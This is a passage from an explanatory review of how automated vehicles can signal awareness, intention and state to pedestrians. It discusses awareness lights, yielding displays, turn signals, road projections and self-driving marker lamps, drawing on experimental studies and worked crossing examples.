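Researchers have noticed the animated face's problem in other designs too. Tran, Parker and Tomitsch (2024), in *Scoping Out the Scalability Issues of Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction*, reviewed 54 papers that discuss traffic with several vehicles or pedestrians. The most common concern, raised in 30 of them, was that people would not know whom a message was for.

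Suppose a man is waiting beside the woman from the earlier example, a metre closer to the approaching car. He partly hides her, and the car's software detects him but not her. When the car is 20 m away, it starts to brake for him. What she learns depends on the display.

| Awareness display | What the woman sees | What she may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| One light for everyone | The light comes on | The car has detected her, which is false |
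| A count of detected people | "1" | The car has missed one of them, but she can't tell which |
| Eyes or lights aimed at a person | They point towards the man | The car has detected her, if she misjudges the direction |
| A message to the detected person's phone | Nothing | The car has missed her, or her phone is not connected |

With a single light, the mistake can become dangerous a few seconds later. The light correctly shows throughout that the car has detected someone, but the man may only be waiting for a friend. When he turns away from the road, the car no longer needs to brake for him and may speed up just as the woman steps out.

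She learns almost nothing from such a light when the man is also there. If the car detects each pedestrian 99 times out of 100, independently of anyone else, and the light never comes on by mistake, there is a 1% chance that the car has missed her. When she is alone, this chance falls to zero once the light comes on. When the man is there too, the light comes on if the car has detected at least one of them, so the chance that it has missed her falls only to (0.01 × 0.99) / (1 − 0.01²), or 0.99%, even though the light looks the same in both cases.

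If the car displayed the number of pedestrians it had detected, two people at the kerb could tell that it had missed one of them, unless it had also detected a third person across the road. The display would then show "2", and the two at the kerb would probably think it had detected them both.

Aiming the message avoids this problem, but only if pedestrians can tell where it points. If the man and woman stand half a metre back from a 3.5 m lane, the directions from the car to each differ by only about a third of a degree when the car is 20 m away. The difference grows to about 5 degrees when the car is 5 m away, but by then it has been braking for 2 seconds. During that time, the woman could easily think that a pair of eyes aimed at the man was aimed at her.

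Pedestrians can wrongly take a vehicle's signal as meant for them, or fail to realize that it is, according to studies that Tran and colleagues review. In one study, a signal not aimed at anyone made people more willing to cross than no signal, even when the car was yielding to someone else. In another, most participants noticed a light signal but did not assume it was for them, although each was the only pedestrian in the scene.

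### Private messages and linked cars

One remedy is to send the message to the pedestrian instead of displaying it on the car. Researchers have tried phones, augmented-reality glasses and lights built into the kerb. In Mahadevan's car study, 5 of 10 participants preferred to hear "I see you" from a phone, because traffic noise or other cars' messages could drown out a speaker on the car. Four preferred to hear it from the car. A phone would solve the problem for the two people at the kerb only if the system knew which phone belonged to the man; otherwise, it might send his confirmation to the woman.

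Telling pedestrians they have been detected is harder with more than one vehicle, because a message from one car doesn't show whether the car in the next lane has detected anyone. In *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles*, Tran, Parker and colleagues (2024) had 32 people cross a two-lane road in virtual reality with no displays, with separate displays and with linked displays. Each separate display projected a green zebra crossing as soon as its own car had stopped. In the linked version, only one car projected a crossing, which stayed red until the other lane was safe and then turned green. The linked cars also showed a Wi-Fi symbol to indicate that they were connected.

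Participants felt safer with the linked displays and crossed more cautiously, but the red crossing confused some of them. It was meant to signal "cross with care", but people are used to red meaning "stop". An earlier study suggested that pedestrians might hesitate to trust linked spoken messages because they think of each vehicle as independent.

These linked displays combined information about whether vehicles were yielding. Cars could share detections in a similar way. If a car in the near lane blocked the next car's view of a pedestrian, it could alert that car, which might prevent a collision even without a display. Sharing detections would not help a car address a particular pedestrian, because everyone can see a crossing projected on the road. Giving each car its own awareness display also has a drawback, since *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026) found that displays on cars in the second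 lane drew more of pedestrians' gaze to those cars.

### When detection fails

An awareness message should use the same detections as the software that controls the brakes. On the Vienna shuttle, the pictograms relied on cameras and a detection program that the researchers had added for the study, while the shuttle steered and braked using its own sensors. The screen could therefore show a pedestrian whom the driving system had missed, or stay blank when the shuttle was already braking for one. This is acceptable in an experiment with a slow shuttle and an operator on board, but it would not be on an ordinary car.

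An awareness signal also has to be fast. The Vienna system took about a quarter of a second to show what its cameras captured, and in that time a car moving at 10 m/s travels 2.5 m.

Detections are often uncertain, so engineers have to decide how certain one must be before the vehicle displays it. The Vienna team hid uncertain detections and showed only one road user at a time, giving priority to pedestrians, then cyclists, then cars. If the system had detected a cyclist waiting near a pedestrian, as well as the pedestrian, the cyclist would have seen only a pictogram of the pedestrian.

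Wrongly telling a pedestrian that she has been detected is more dangerous than failing to tell her. If the car mistakes a signpost for a person and its display lights up, a woman standing beside the post may step out in front of a car that has not detected her. If the car has detected her but the display stays dark, she will probably wait. This is a reason to light the display only for very certain detections. But a stricter rule will also keep the display dark more often for people the car has detected, and they will learn to ignore it.

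If the display were reliable, a dark one would be the more informative signal. When a car detects 99 pedestrians out of 100, the light usually confirms what a pedestrian would have assumed anyway, while darkness warns her of the rare failure. The strength of that warning depends on the other reasons a display might be dark:

| Which cars have a working display | Chance that a car with no light showing has missed her |
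|---|---|
| All of them | 100% |
| 99 in 100 | about 50% |
| Half of them | about 2% |

The table is based on the assumption that a lone pedestrian cannot tell a broken or missing display from one that is off. While only some cars have displays, a car without a lit one gives her little reason to worry. Once nearly all cars have them, she should take the same sight as a warning.

Pedestrians may also pay less attention to the car itself. In Mahadevan's car study, 5 of 10 participants felt that the displays reduced their responsibility for deciding when to cross, and one said the cues would "reduce my responsibility to zero". Someone who thinks this way would be less likely to notice a false confirmation. *Designing for Projection-based Communication between Autonomous Vehicles and Pedestrians* (2024) describes a safe way to study such failures, using a virtual car with a sensor that the researchers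 could switch off while people were trying to cross.

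## Intention: telling pedestrians what the vehicle will do

A car that has detected the woman at the kerb may still drive on, so she also needs to know whether it will stop. An intention message can show her this if it comes at the right time.

### When the message has to come

A yielding message helps from the moment the car's software has decided to stop until the car's motion makes the decision obvious. A message that the car will keep going helps while the pedestrian is still undecided. Most of the doubt is about cars 3 to 7 seconds away, or about 30 to 70 m at 10 m/s, so the display would have to be readable from that distance. A message that the car is about to start should come early enough for someone who has just stepped out to reach the other side, which takes 2.7 seconds in the running example.

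In that example, the car begins to brake 20 m from the crossing and stops 4 seconds later. Suppose it can display "Stopping", and the woman needs one second to notice the word, understand it and step out.

| | "Stopping" appears as braking begins | "Stopping" appears 2 seconds later | No message, and she waits until the car has stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the car's motion has shown her by then | Nothing | The car has lost half its speed | The car is standing still |
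| When she steps out | After 1 s, with the car 11.25 m away | After 3 s, with the car 1.25 m away | After 5 s |
| When she reaches the far side of the lane | 3.7 s | 5.7 s | 7.7 s |

The early message saves her four seconds compared with waiting for the car to stop. She is out of the lane before the car would have stopped, so it may not need to stop. But she has to take the message on trust. If the message is wrong and the car keeps its speed, the car reaches the crossing after 2 seconds, when she is 1.3 m into the lane. The later message saves only two seconds, and a pedestrian who judges braking well would hardly need it, but she can check it against the two seconds of braking she has already watched.

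Experiments confirm that early messages make people cross sooner. De Winter and Dodou (2022, *External human–machine interfaces*) describe a virtual-reality study in which a car began to brake 35 m from the pedestrian and its display changed at 50, 35 or 20 m. Participants held down a button while they felt safe to cross. The display had the largest effect when it changed at 50 m, before the car had slowed. Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020, *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*) had people walk across a simulated road and found that they stepped out earlier when a band of light came on one second before braking than one second after.

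A human driver's plan is vague and private, and drivers have no standard signal for "I am going to slow down" before they touch the brake. An automated car has already computed its path and could show part of it. De Winter and Dodou call this kind of gain "superhuman performance". However, the plan may change, and an earlier message leaves more time for that to happen.

### The AVIP experiments

One of the best-known intention displays comes from a group of Swedish researchers and vehicle makers. Habibovic, Malmsten Lundgren and colleagues (2018), in *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians*, call it AVIP, short for automated vehicle interaction principle. They began with what pedestrians need, drawing on earlier research, a field study, a survey with photographs and discussions among experts. They concluded that pedestrians should:

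- be able to tell whether a car is driving itself, so that they don't rely on the behaviour of someone who isn't in control;
- learn what the car will do next, since its motion already shows what it is doing now;
- no longer have to look for eye contact;
- decide for themselves when and where to cross, because the car may not know about dangers from other traffic;
- find the encounter calm, because calm people are more likely to make safe and predictable decisions.

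The team sketched seven designs, and a board of experts chose a one-metre strip of white-yellow lights along the top of the windscreen. The team ruled out red, green, blue and amber because these colours already have other uses in traffic.

| Message | What the strip does |
|---|---|
| "I'm in automated mode" | The middle section is lit |
| "I'm about to yield" | The light spreads from the middle to both ends |
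| "I'm waiting" | The whole strip pulses slowly |
| "I'm about to start driving" | The light shrinks back to the middle |

Only the "automated mode" signal is purely a state message. The car turns on the yielding signal when it plans to yield to anyone and cancels it if the plan changes, for example because the pedestrian walks away from the crossing.

To test AVIP, the team used a Wizard of Oz set-up, in which a hidden person does the work of the machine. They concealed the steering wheel of a right-hand-drive Volvo and fitted a dummy one on the left. The person behind the dummy wheel read a newspaper whenever the car was supposed to be driving itself. All 33 participants in the two experiments believed that the car was driving itself at those times.

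The first experiment took place on a dead-end street, where nine people stood at the kerb and imagined a zebra crossing. The car approached at 12 km/h, the yielding signal came on 45 m away, and braking began at 20 m. The signal preceded the braking by more than 7 seconds, so people had ample time to see it. Eight of the nine noticed the lights at their first encounter but could not work out what the lights were for. After an explanation, all nine correctly interpreted every signal except the one for automated mode, which confused two of them. Three people would have started to cross before the car stopped when the strip was on, compared with one when it was off. Several people found the pulsing "I'm waiting" signal unhelpful, and the team dropped it.

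In the second experiment, 24 people crossed a lane in a parking garage to reach a parking meter, and rated how safe they felt from 1 to 5. When a car approached, the median rating was 5 for an ordinary car whose driver sought eye contact, 3 for the automated car without lights, and 5 for the automated car with lights. For a car already standing still, the corresponding medians were 5, 4 and 5. The lights made no clear difference when the car drove past before people reached the lane.

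The newspaper probably explains some of the drop from 5 to 3. People were comparing a driver who looked at them with one who was conspicuously ignoring the road, and an empty seat might have worried them less. The team also used a statistical test meant for separate groups, though the same 24 people gave all the ratings. A two-point gap on a five-point scale is still large, but the ratings measure how safe people felt, and Habibovic and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say whether anyone was actually safer.

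Participants also read more into the lights than the designers intended. AVIP has no awareness message, yet one person said it "showed clearly it has noticed me", and another compared it to eye contact with the driver. This inference is sound for a lone pedestrian, but with two people at the kerb it would be as risky as the shared awareness light in the earlier example.

### Stating the plan or giving advice

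AVIP shows what the car will do and leaves the decision to the pedestrian. A car could instead give advice, such as "Walk". In most tests, people find advice clearer.

The largest comparison of wordings is by Bazilinskyy, Dodou and de Winter (2022), in *Crowdsourced Assessment of 227 Text-Based eHMIs for a Crossing Scenario*. They put 227 short texts, in English or Spanish, on a photograph of an approaching car. A total of 1,438 people took part online, and the team kept 908 of them after removing those who had not finished, had not read the instructions or had taken part twice. Each person saw 80 of the texts and moved a slider between 0 and 100 to show how willing they would be to cross. A text counted as compelling if its average was far from 50 in either direction:

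compellingness = 2 × |average willingness − 50|

An average of 50 gives a score of 0, and an average of either 25 or 75 gives 50.

Texts worded from the pedestrian's perspective (egocentric) were more compelling than texts worded from the vehicle's (allocentric), and people answered them faster. "Continue please" was the strongest English invitation to cross, and "Do not walk please" was the strongest deterrent. Many descriptions of the car left people undecided. "Vehicle slows down" averaged 52 and "Yielding" 46, perhaps because a car can slow down without stopping. "I see you" also averaged 52, so these participants did not treat it as a promise to stop, although some designers of car eyes assume people will.

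Some allocentric texts had strong effects on average. "I am accelerating" was the second-strongest deterrent of all 227 texts, and "Vehicle stops" made people almost as willing to cross as "Walk" did. Both leave little doubt about what the car is doing, while "Slowing down" is less clear. A designer who wants to avoid giving advice may therefore lose less clarity than the overall comparison suggests, provided the text refers to stopping rather than braking.

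Each extra character in a message also added about 59 milliseconds to the response time in the team's model. The Swiss company Rinspeed once proposed a 51-character message that begins "Car slows down" and then says people can cross safely. By this model, people would take about 2.5 seconds longer to respond to it than to "Stopping", which is more than half the time the car in the running example takes to stop.

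The study is limited because it showed the car in a photograph, not in motion, and because more than half of the people analysed lived in Venezuela. Spanish speakers responded more strongly to Spanish texts than to English ones, which is a problem for cars that cross borders. More importantly, the score measures how strongly a text influences people, not whether it leads them to the right decision. Bazilinskyy and colleagues point out that "Cross please" could be dangerous because it is compelling, if it stops someone from checking the road.

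Icons give a similar result. Weiß, Eisele and Petzoldt (2022), in *External Human-Machine-Interfaces on Automated Vehicles*, showed 85 people a picture of a car with an icon on its grille and asked them to decide as quickly as possible whether they could cross. The clarity score is 100% if everyone answers correctly and 0% if the answers split evenly.

| The icon refers to | Meaning | Clarity | Average response time |
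|---|---|---|---|
| The pedestrian | You can cross | 95% | 1.7 s |
| The pedestrian | You cannot cross | 93% | 2.0 s |
| The vehicle | I will yield | 51% | 2.6 s |
| The vehicle | I will not yield | 40% | 3.1 s |

If the car in the running example showed one of these icons as it began to brake, it would be 6.6 m away by the time an average participant responded to the pedestrian icon for yielding, but only about 2.5 m away by the time they responded to the vehicle icon.

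Many researchers nevertheless prefer messages about the vehicle, and according to de Winter and Dodou, guidance from the International Organization for Standardization also discourages instructions. The main reason is that a car can signal what it will do itself, but pedestrians may take "Walk" to mean that the car in the next lane will stop too. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* reports evidence of this danger from a virtual-reality experiment in which 32 participants crossed a road with an automated car in one lane and a human-driven car in the other. When the automated car yielded and displayed "WALK" from 25 m away, participants rated their attention to the surroundings at 6.3 out of 10, compared with 7.3 when it had no display. When it did not yield and displayed "DON'T WALK", they left themselves smaller margins in front of the human-driven car. However,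 the experiment did not test a message such as "Stopping", so the distraction may come from the presence of a display rather than from the instruction.

Advice is also a problem when several pedestrians are present. "Walk" is an instruction to everyone who can read it, including people the car has not detected. "Stopping" is at least true for all of them, though some may wrongly conclude that the car is stopping for them. If a car tells someone to cross and another vehicle hits them, the instruction could also count against the car's maker or operator in a liability claim.

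The best reply is De Winter and Dodou's point that pedestrian signals at junctions already tell people when to walk, and nobody thinks the signals reckless. They suggest that an instruction from a car would be just as acceptable if the car could determine with certainty that crossing was safe. But a pedestrian signal is part of a system that also stops the traffic. A car can stop only itself, so it would have to predict correctly what every other vehicle near the crossing was going to do.

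### Messages that the car will not yield

Warning pedestrians that a car will not stop seems sensible, since stepping out in front of it could kill them. The objection is that people misunderstand such warnings more often than messages that the car will yield, and that the mistake is more dangerous. A pedestrian who misreads an icon for not yielding may walk into the road, while misreading one for yielding only makes her wait unnecessarily. In the experiment by Weiß and colleagues, at least 30% of answers to the vehicle icon for not yielding were wrong, and the team advises caution with such messages.

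Negation is part of the trouble. The icon for not yielding was the yielding icon crossed out, so participants had to work out what the original meant and then reverse it. The text "Won't go" averaged 48, and participants disagreed very widely, presumably because some took it to be about the car and others about themselves. "I will not stop" also contains a negative, but it strongly deterred people from crossing because it is clear who is not stopping. "Stop" made people less willing to cross, so most seem to have read it as an order rather than a statement of what the car would do.

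Warnings can help when people understand them. The "DON'T WALK" display made participants feel safer and helped them recognise sooner that the car would not yield. But one version of the system showed its message only when the software classified the car's and pedestrian's intentions as conflicting, such as when both meant to go first. The message appeared in just 17 of 32 encounters with a car that kept going, and in all 32 with a car that yielded. The intention of a car that does not slow down is already fairly clear, so a constant warning may add little except distraction.

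Designers could also leave out the warning and use the display only to signal that the car will yield. A dark display would then mean that the car may not stop. This works better for intention than for awareness, because a pedestrian who reads a missing or broken display the same way will wait.

### Whether motion is enough

Some researchers think that cars need no intention display because their motion already shows what they are going to do. De Winter and Dodou collect the arguments on both sides. Against displays, they note that drivers rarely signal and that people easily cross in front of seemingly driverless cars. Displays also have to compete for attention, and in a trial on busy streets, pedestrians often failed to notice a light strip that showed what the car would do.

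One argument for displays is that people often misread motion. An analysis of 56 crashes at European intersections in which vehicles hit pedestrians or cyclists found that 36 of the people hit had seen the vehicle but misjudged the situation. Some assumed the driver had noticed them and would adjust, and others misjudged their timing. An intention display might have helped some of them, but not those who misjudged their own speed.

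In the running example, the woman could learn least from the car's motion in the first second of braking and after it had stopped. The motion of a car creeping forward is also ambiguous, since the car could be about to stop or pull away. Habibovic and colleagues add the case of a car that slows before turning at a junction, which someone nearby could easily mistake for yielding.

Engineers could try to make the vehicle's motion more expressive, but pedestrians may misread it. De Winter and Dodou describe an online experiment in which 1,104 people watched a car shift sideways in its lane to signal that it would stop. The effect was small, and many people thought the car was swerving to avoid them or that something had gone wrong.

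Much of this dispute disappears when we ask what a display adds at a given moment. Several experiments have tested this by varying braking and display together. Tian, Luo and Tan (2025), in *The Interaction Effects of Autonomous Vehicle Deceleration Style and eHMI Presence*, showed 23 people videos of a car slowing from 50 km/h. The car braked gently throughout, braked hard, or began gently and then had to brake hard at the end. Participants swiped up or down on a tablet to show how willing they were to cross.

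The third style was ambiguous, because the car seemed to be yielding at first but was still moving fast later. When the car had no display, people were clearly less willing to cross in front of it three seconds before it stopped than in front of the gently braking car. With a display, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The display also reduced anxiety for all three styles. But it showed "please cross" in Chinese, so the experiment tested advice rather than a statement of intention. Participants found the text hard to read while the car was moving.

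Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Study on the Effects of the Dynamic Features of Light-Based eHMI*, showed 40 students videos of a car with moving or blinking headlights. The lights influenced decisions mainly when the car kept a constant speed or was further away. Once the car was braking, its motion had more influence than the lights. This fits the idea that people turn to a display when they can learn little from the car's motion. It is also somewhat worrying, because an ambiguous light could tempt people to step in front of a car that isn't slowing down.

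These two experiments used videos, but *From Visions to Reality* (Lau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports a field test. Forty-three people crossed in front of a real van on a closed track in Germany. A hidden driver drove the van toward them at 30 km/h and braked either gently from 27.5 m or harder from 20 m. A band of cyan light was off, lit steadily to show that the van was driving itself, or began to pulse at 27.5 m to show that it would yield. On average, people started to cross 1.5 seconds after braking began when the light pulsed, compared with 2.5 seconds when it was off. The steady light did not make them start earlier than no light.

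So a clear intention message can save pedestrians about a second even when the braking is real and easy to see. The participants had learned beforehand what the pulsing meant and were told to cross as soon as they recognised that the van would yield. Untrained pedestrians would probably gain less at first.

### When display and motion disagree

The van's pulsing light, which meant "yielding", came on at the same distance whether the van braked early or late. When it braked late, the light pulsed for about 0.9 seconds before the van began to slow, and during that time the van's motion suggested that it would not yield.

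In Lau and colleagues' study, people set off about 2 seconds after the light began to pulse, whether the van braked early or late. They appear to have responded to the light, and the timing of the braking hardly mattered. Seven of the 43 participants stepped out before the van had begun to slow. Lau and colleagues report that, measured from the start of braking, people set off sooner when the van braked late (1.08 seconds, compared with 1.96). They suggest that harder braking at closer range is easier to see, but late braking also began 0.9 seconds later, which accounts for the difference. Participants trusted the van less when it braked late (5.2 out of 7, compared with 5.8), so they followed the display even though the mismatch between the light and the braking bothered them.

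Other research gives more weight to the car's motion. In a field study by Dey and colleagues, summarised by Lau's team, a yielding light made people more willing to cross when the car braked early or gently than when it braked aggressively or not at all. Participants reported their willingness but did not cross.

The clearest evidence of over-reliance comes from Kaleefathullah and colleagues. They had 60 people make 50 crossings each in a University of Leeds simulator that let them walk freely across a projected road. A car approached at 48 km/h and either yielded or drove on. Most times it yielded, a bright white band pulsed around it. Participants had read beforehand that the band meant the car was yielding, and 18 times in a row the car did yield when the band appeared. On the 37th crossing, the band came on when the car was 38 m away, but the car kept its speed and would arrive in less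 than 3 seconds.

About 35% of participants walked onto the road, and some of them ended up in the virtual car's path. The team had already excluded seven people who often walked out in front of cars that were not yielding, and the rest had almost always waited when a car drove on without the light, so recklessness does not explain the result. Many of those who stepped out began to walk as soon as the light came on, and realised too late that the car wasn't slowing.

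At the first failure, the rate of this mistake did not differ significantly between people used to the band lighting up before the car braked (the early group) and people used to seeing it light up one second after braking began (the late group). The researchers had expected more mistakes in the early group, because the late group had always had some motion to check the band against. When the band failed again on the last crossing, some people in the late group still stepped out, but nobody in the early group did. The researchers suggest that the early group had learned to wait for the car to slow, and that the late group had too little time to form this habit.

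People may have been bolder because a simulator cannot injure them, and a display that lights up on a car at constant speed would be a serious fault. But a car that is working properly can mislead pedestrians in the same way. Suppose the car in the running example is yielding to a child 15 m beyond the woman's crossing. It shows "Stopping" 20 m before it reaches her and begins to brake, more gently than before because it has 35 m to stop. The display is true, and the braking seems to confirm it. If she steps out one second later, the car reaches the crossing at about 24 km/h when she is in the middle of the lane. To avoid her, it would have to brake more than twice as hard from the moment she stepped out.

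Kaleefathullah and colleagues recommend teaching pedestrians that a display may be meant for someone else. Engineers could also show the message only after braking has begun, which would prevent the mismatch in Lau's test but lose most of the time an early message saves. With either measure, the woman still wouldn't know where the car is going to stop. A display could project a stopping line on the road, so that she could see whether it lay before or beyond her crossing.

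## Indication and state: conventional signals and the self-driving lamp

Automated cars have turn signals and stop lamps, just as ordinary cars do. Pedestrians already know what these mean, whereas they would have to learn the meaning of a line projected on the road. How useful these signals are to a pedestrian depends on where she is standing and what she already expects the car to do.

### What a turn signal adds

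A turn signal shows which way a car will go, but not whether it will yield. Suppose the woman from the running example is waiting to cross a main road just before a junction, and an approaching car slows down. If its turn signal is flashing, the car is probably slowing for the turn just beyond her rather than for her. She now knows more about where the car is going, but should be less confident that it will yield.

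If she is crossing the side road instead, a car that goes straight on will not cross her path, so she would like to treat a dark turn signal as a sign of safety. Whether she can depends on how reliably cars signal. If one car in four turns into the side road and drivers signal three-quarters of their turns, about 1 in 13 of the cars with no signal showing will turn. If automated cars signalled 999 turns out of 1,000, the figure would be about 1 in 3,000. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a dark turn signal is much stronger evidence of safety on a car that almost always signals its turns. To use that evidence, she has to know that the car is driving itself, which a state message would tell her.

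Researchers have paid little attention to turning vehicles. Tran and colleagues found that only 23 of 620 publications focus on particular manoeuvres or encounters, and these include bottlenecks and passenger pick-ups as well as turns.

### A brake lamp at the front

Brake lamps are at the back of a car because the driver behind needs to know at once that it is braking. Pedestrians in front can't see them, so some designers have proposed adding a brake lamp at the front.

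In the running example, such a lamp would come on when the car was 20 m away, before the woman could tell from its motion that it was braking. But the lamp would show only that the brakes were on, so the car described earlier that brakes for two seconds and then holds its speed would light the same lamp at the same moment. If she stepped out one second after the lamp came on, that car would reach the crossing two seconds later, when she was 2.6 m into the 3.5 m lane and perhaps still in its path. The lamp would go out only one second before the car arrived, when she was already on the road.

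A front brake lamp shows only that the vehicle is slowing. In the online comparison of 227 texts, a text with that meaning left people undecided, so some people would probably still hesitate when they saw the lamp.

The lamp might help more once the car has stopped and the woman can learn nothing from its motion. It stays lit while the car holds its brakes, and when it goes out, the car may be about to move. However, she needs 2.7 seconds to cross the lane, and a car can set off almost as soon as it releases its brakes. Engineers could make the lamp go out a few seconds earlier, but it would then show the car's plan, and anyone who read it as a brake lamp would be misled.

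### Signals projected on the road

One proposal would project the turn signal onto the road, so that people nearby can see which way a car is turning without looking at its lamps. Driving Vision News' *关于光源类别通用规范的综合决议 (R.E.5)* (2025) describes the version that the United Nations working party on vehicle lighting considered in October 2025. A car could project straight lines at the front and rear on each side, but only below 15 km/h and never together with its hazard lights. France, Germany, Italy and Japan supported the proposal, and the United Kingdom had reservations.

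The evidence is disputed. GTB, an international group of lighting experts, told the working party that research from six countries confirms safety benefits and a lack of confusion, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of papers on vehicle regulation. GTB also pointed out that most collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users happen near urban junctions while vehicles are turning. The European Cyclists' Federation and the International Federation of Pedestrians replied, in GlobalAutoRegs' summary of their paper, that the available studies do not show fewer conflicts or crashes in real traffic. They also fear that the projection would shift responsibility onto people who already have the right of way. Their objection about the evidence seems right, because people can understand a signal without having fewer accidents. In April 2026 the working party decided to keep discussing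 the proposal, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Lighting and Light-signalling* (2026).

A car could also project its whole path. *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces* (Yue, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this for places where vehicles and pedestrians mix without fixed priority. Eighteen people in virtual-reality headsets walked through a copy of part of a university campus, among small automated vehicles moving at up to 10 km/h. Its PaveFlow system drew each vehicle's expected path in cyan up to three seconds ahead, or about 8 m at top speed, and kept updating it. Participants spent about three minutes in each of three conditions: several vehicles without projections, several with them, and one with them.

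With several vehicles around, people felt safer, trusted the vehicles more and found the task less demanding when they could see the projected paths. In interviews, 8 of the 18 participants showed a better understanding of movements such as turning and going straight. But 7 had trouble telling when vehicles were slowing or stopping while several paths were changing at once. The projections also affected people's views on priority. Eight participants believed pedestrians should go first in such places and felt that the paths invaded their space, while six thought neither side had absolute priority and were content to yield.

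All participants were between 18 and 34, and sixteen were women. The results are ratings and comments, so they cannot show whether anyone walked more safely. Yue and colleagues did not compare the paths with a simpler display, such as a light that signals yielding. Their published statistics allow for one participant too many, but correcting this would not change the conclusions.

Path projection could solve a problem from the previous section, where a car truthfully showed "Stopping" but would stop beyond the woman's crossing. The table shows where a three-second path would end for three cars, each 20 m from the crossing and moving at 10 m/s.

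| What the car is about to do | Where its projected path ends |
|---|---|
| Brake to a stop at the crossing | 1.25 m before the crossing |
| Brake to a stop 15 m beyond it | 3.6 m beyond the start of the crossing |
| Keep its speed | 10 m beyond the start of the crossing |

The word "Stopping" would be true of the first two cars, but only one of their paths would cross hers. She would still have to see the line clearly, and Yue and colleagues note that daylight, bad weather, glare and uneven ground can all make projections hard to see. The law is another obstacle. Tran and colleagues report that UN Regulation No. 149 allows only white symbols in road projections.

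According to GlobalAutoRegs, Korean researchers told a UN task force that projected messages cut the time pedestrians took to decide whether to cross by 3.64 seconds, and that everyone decided to cross when the message was that the car would yield. The second result is reassuring only if the car does yield, as the Leeds simulator experiment showed.

### Are familiar signals taken for granted?

Respondents in the Uppsala survey ranked indication below awareness and intention. They may have seen little reason to ask for turn signals because they assumed every car would have them, not because they find them useless. Switching the signals off in an experiment and observing how people cross would better test how much pedestrians rely on them.

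Turn signals have the large practical advantage of being familiar, so they need no explanation, unlike the AVIP light strip. Tran and colleagues point out that people once saw turn signals and brake lights as optional additions to hand signals, and that their colour and placement became standard only gradually. A new signal would have to go through the same process, while an automated car can use its turn signals from the first day. The robotaxi company Zoox relies on turn signals, together with coloured lights.

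Familiar signals also have a drawback, because pedestrians have learned from human drivers that a car may turn without signalling, and they will probably be just as cautious around automated cars that always signal.

### Movement, faults and mode

A state message can show whether a car is moving or stopped, whether it has a fault, or whether it is driving itself.

Pedestrians can usually see whether a car is moving, so a message about its motion matters most when the car has almost stopped, or has stopped and might set off again. *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* describes two designs. One is a cyan light bar that glows steadily while the car is driving, pulses while it is yielding and goes dark when it has stopped. The other shows the words "DRIVING", "YIELDING" and "STOPPED". The light bar goes dark just when a pedestrian can no longer learn anything from the car's motion,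 and a dark bar looks the same as a broken one. "STOPPED" is clearer, but it does not show how long the car will stay stopped.

The same team tested visual displays in virtual reality with 32 people, half of them deaf or hard of hearing. Participants stepped into the road sooner with a visual display than without one. Spoken messages improved trust and perceived safety but did not make people step out sooner. The visual displays signalled both yielding and stopping, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of the state message.

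Some designers would show the car's speed. *eHMI* (Carmona, Guindel and colleagues, 2021) describes a design with a speed display and gives the argument that such information helps pedestrians decide and feel safer. But speed alone doesn't indicate what the car will do next. The car that brakes to a stop and the one that brakes for two seconds and drives on would both show "18 km/h" 5 m from the crossing.

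Fault messages have received less attention, although they affect how far a pedestrian can trust everything else the car displays. One of Yue's participants thought a yielding vehicle had malfunctioned. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because someone who thinks a faulty car is waiting for her may walk in front of it as it restarts. In 2022 a UN expert group suggested that existing lamps might be enough to show that an automated car has begun an emergency procedure to reach a safe state, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *FRAV recommendations on AV external signalling* (2022). Hazard lights are the obvious candidate. People know them well, but drivers also use them when stopping to unload, so they would not show a pedestrian that the car itself had a problem.

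### The case for and against showing automated mode

A pedestrian who looks into an automated car may see an empty driver's seat or someone reading behind the wheel. Either would be alarming in an ordinary car. A lamp that shows the car is driving itself lets the pedestrian understand why, and gives them a reason to ignore a wave from a person who isn't in control.

The lamp could also help people form accurate expectations. Automated cars may turn out to signal every turn and brake consistently, but pedestrians can use that knowledge only if they can recognise these cars. *Marker Lights for Automated Driving*, a position paper from the German motoring club ADAC, favours the lamps partly for this reason. ADAC adds that they would alert people to look for any other signals such cars may use in future.

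Other supporters give good reasons for marker lamps that have little to do with helping pedestrians cross the road. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Japanese vehicle-safety laboratory argues that the lamps would improve social acceptance, help the police manage traffic and enforce the law, and let emergency vehicles pass more smoothly. A police officer who sees someone at the wheel with a phone, for example, needs to know whether that person is driving.

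The main weakness of a mode message is that it leaves out what the car will do. In the running example, the lamp would look the same throughout the encounter, and it would look the same on a car that drove straight through the crossing.

The lamp may also invite people to test or bully the car. A pedestrian who believes that an automated car will always stop for her has less reason to wait, and the lamp would show her which cars are driving themselves. But the car can't always stop in time. Even with emergency braking of 8 m/s², a car moving at 10 m/s needs more than 6 m to stop. Researchers have studied people harassing automated vehicles on public roads, and Tran and colleagues found a General Motors patent for dealing with such harassment. The car would first respond with lights and sounds, and could then change its route or notify the authorities.

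OICA, the international association of car manufacturers, made a broader case against the lamps in April 2026. Its position paper, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, finds no demonstrated net safety benefit in real traffic and warns of violence against marked vehicles, risks to children travelling in them, cargo robbery, and people imitating the signal. Carmakers have a commercial interest in avoiding new requirements, but they have not consistently opposed the lamps. In 2023 OICA helped organise a demonstration of a test car fitted with them (GlobalAutoRegs, *AVSR task force demonstration of ADS marker lamps*, 2023).

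The security argument against a lamp applies mainly to vehicles that would otherwise look ordinary. Anyone who wants to bother a robotaxi can already recognise it by its roof sensors, so a lamp would make little difference. A privately owned car that drives itself on some roads is harder to recognise, so a lamp would expose it more. But pedestrians are also most likely to mistake the occupant of such a car for its driver, which strengthens the argument for a lamp.

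### Does knowing the mode change how people cross?

The evidence so far suggests that a self-driving lamp has little effect on how people cross. In the closest test, a German field experiment with a real van, the steady light for automated mode did not make people set off any earlier. The virtual-reality study that Merat and colleagues summarise is consistent with this, since people crossed similarly with and without a driver.

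Knowing the mode may have more effect on how people feel. In the AVIP garage experiment, the light strip restored the sense of safety that people lost when the car seemed to be driving itself. But the strip also showed that the car was about to yield, so the experiment cannot show that a lamp that signals only automated mode would reassure people.

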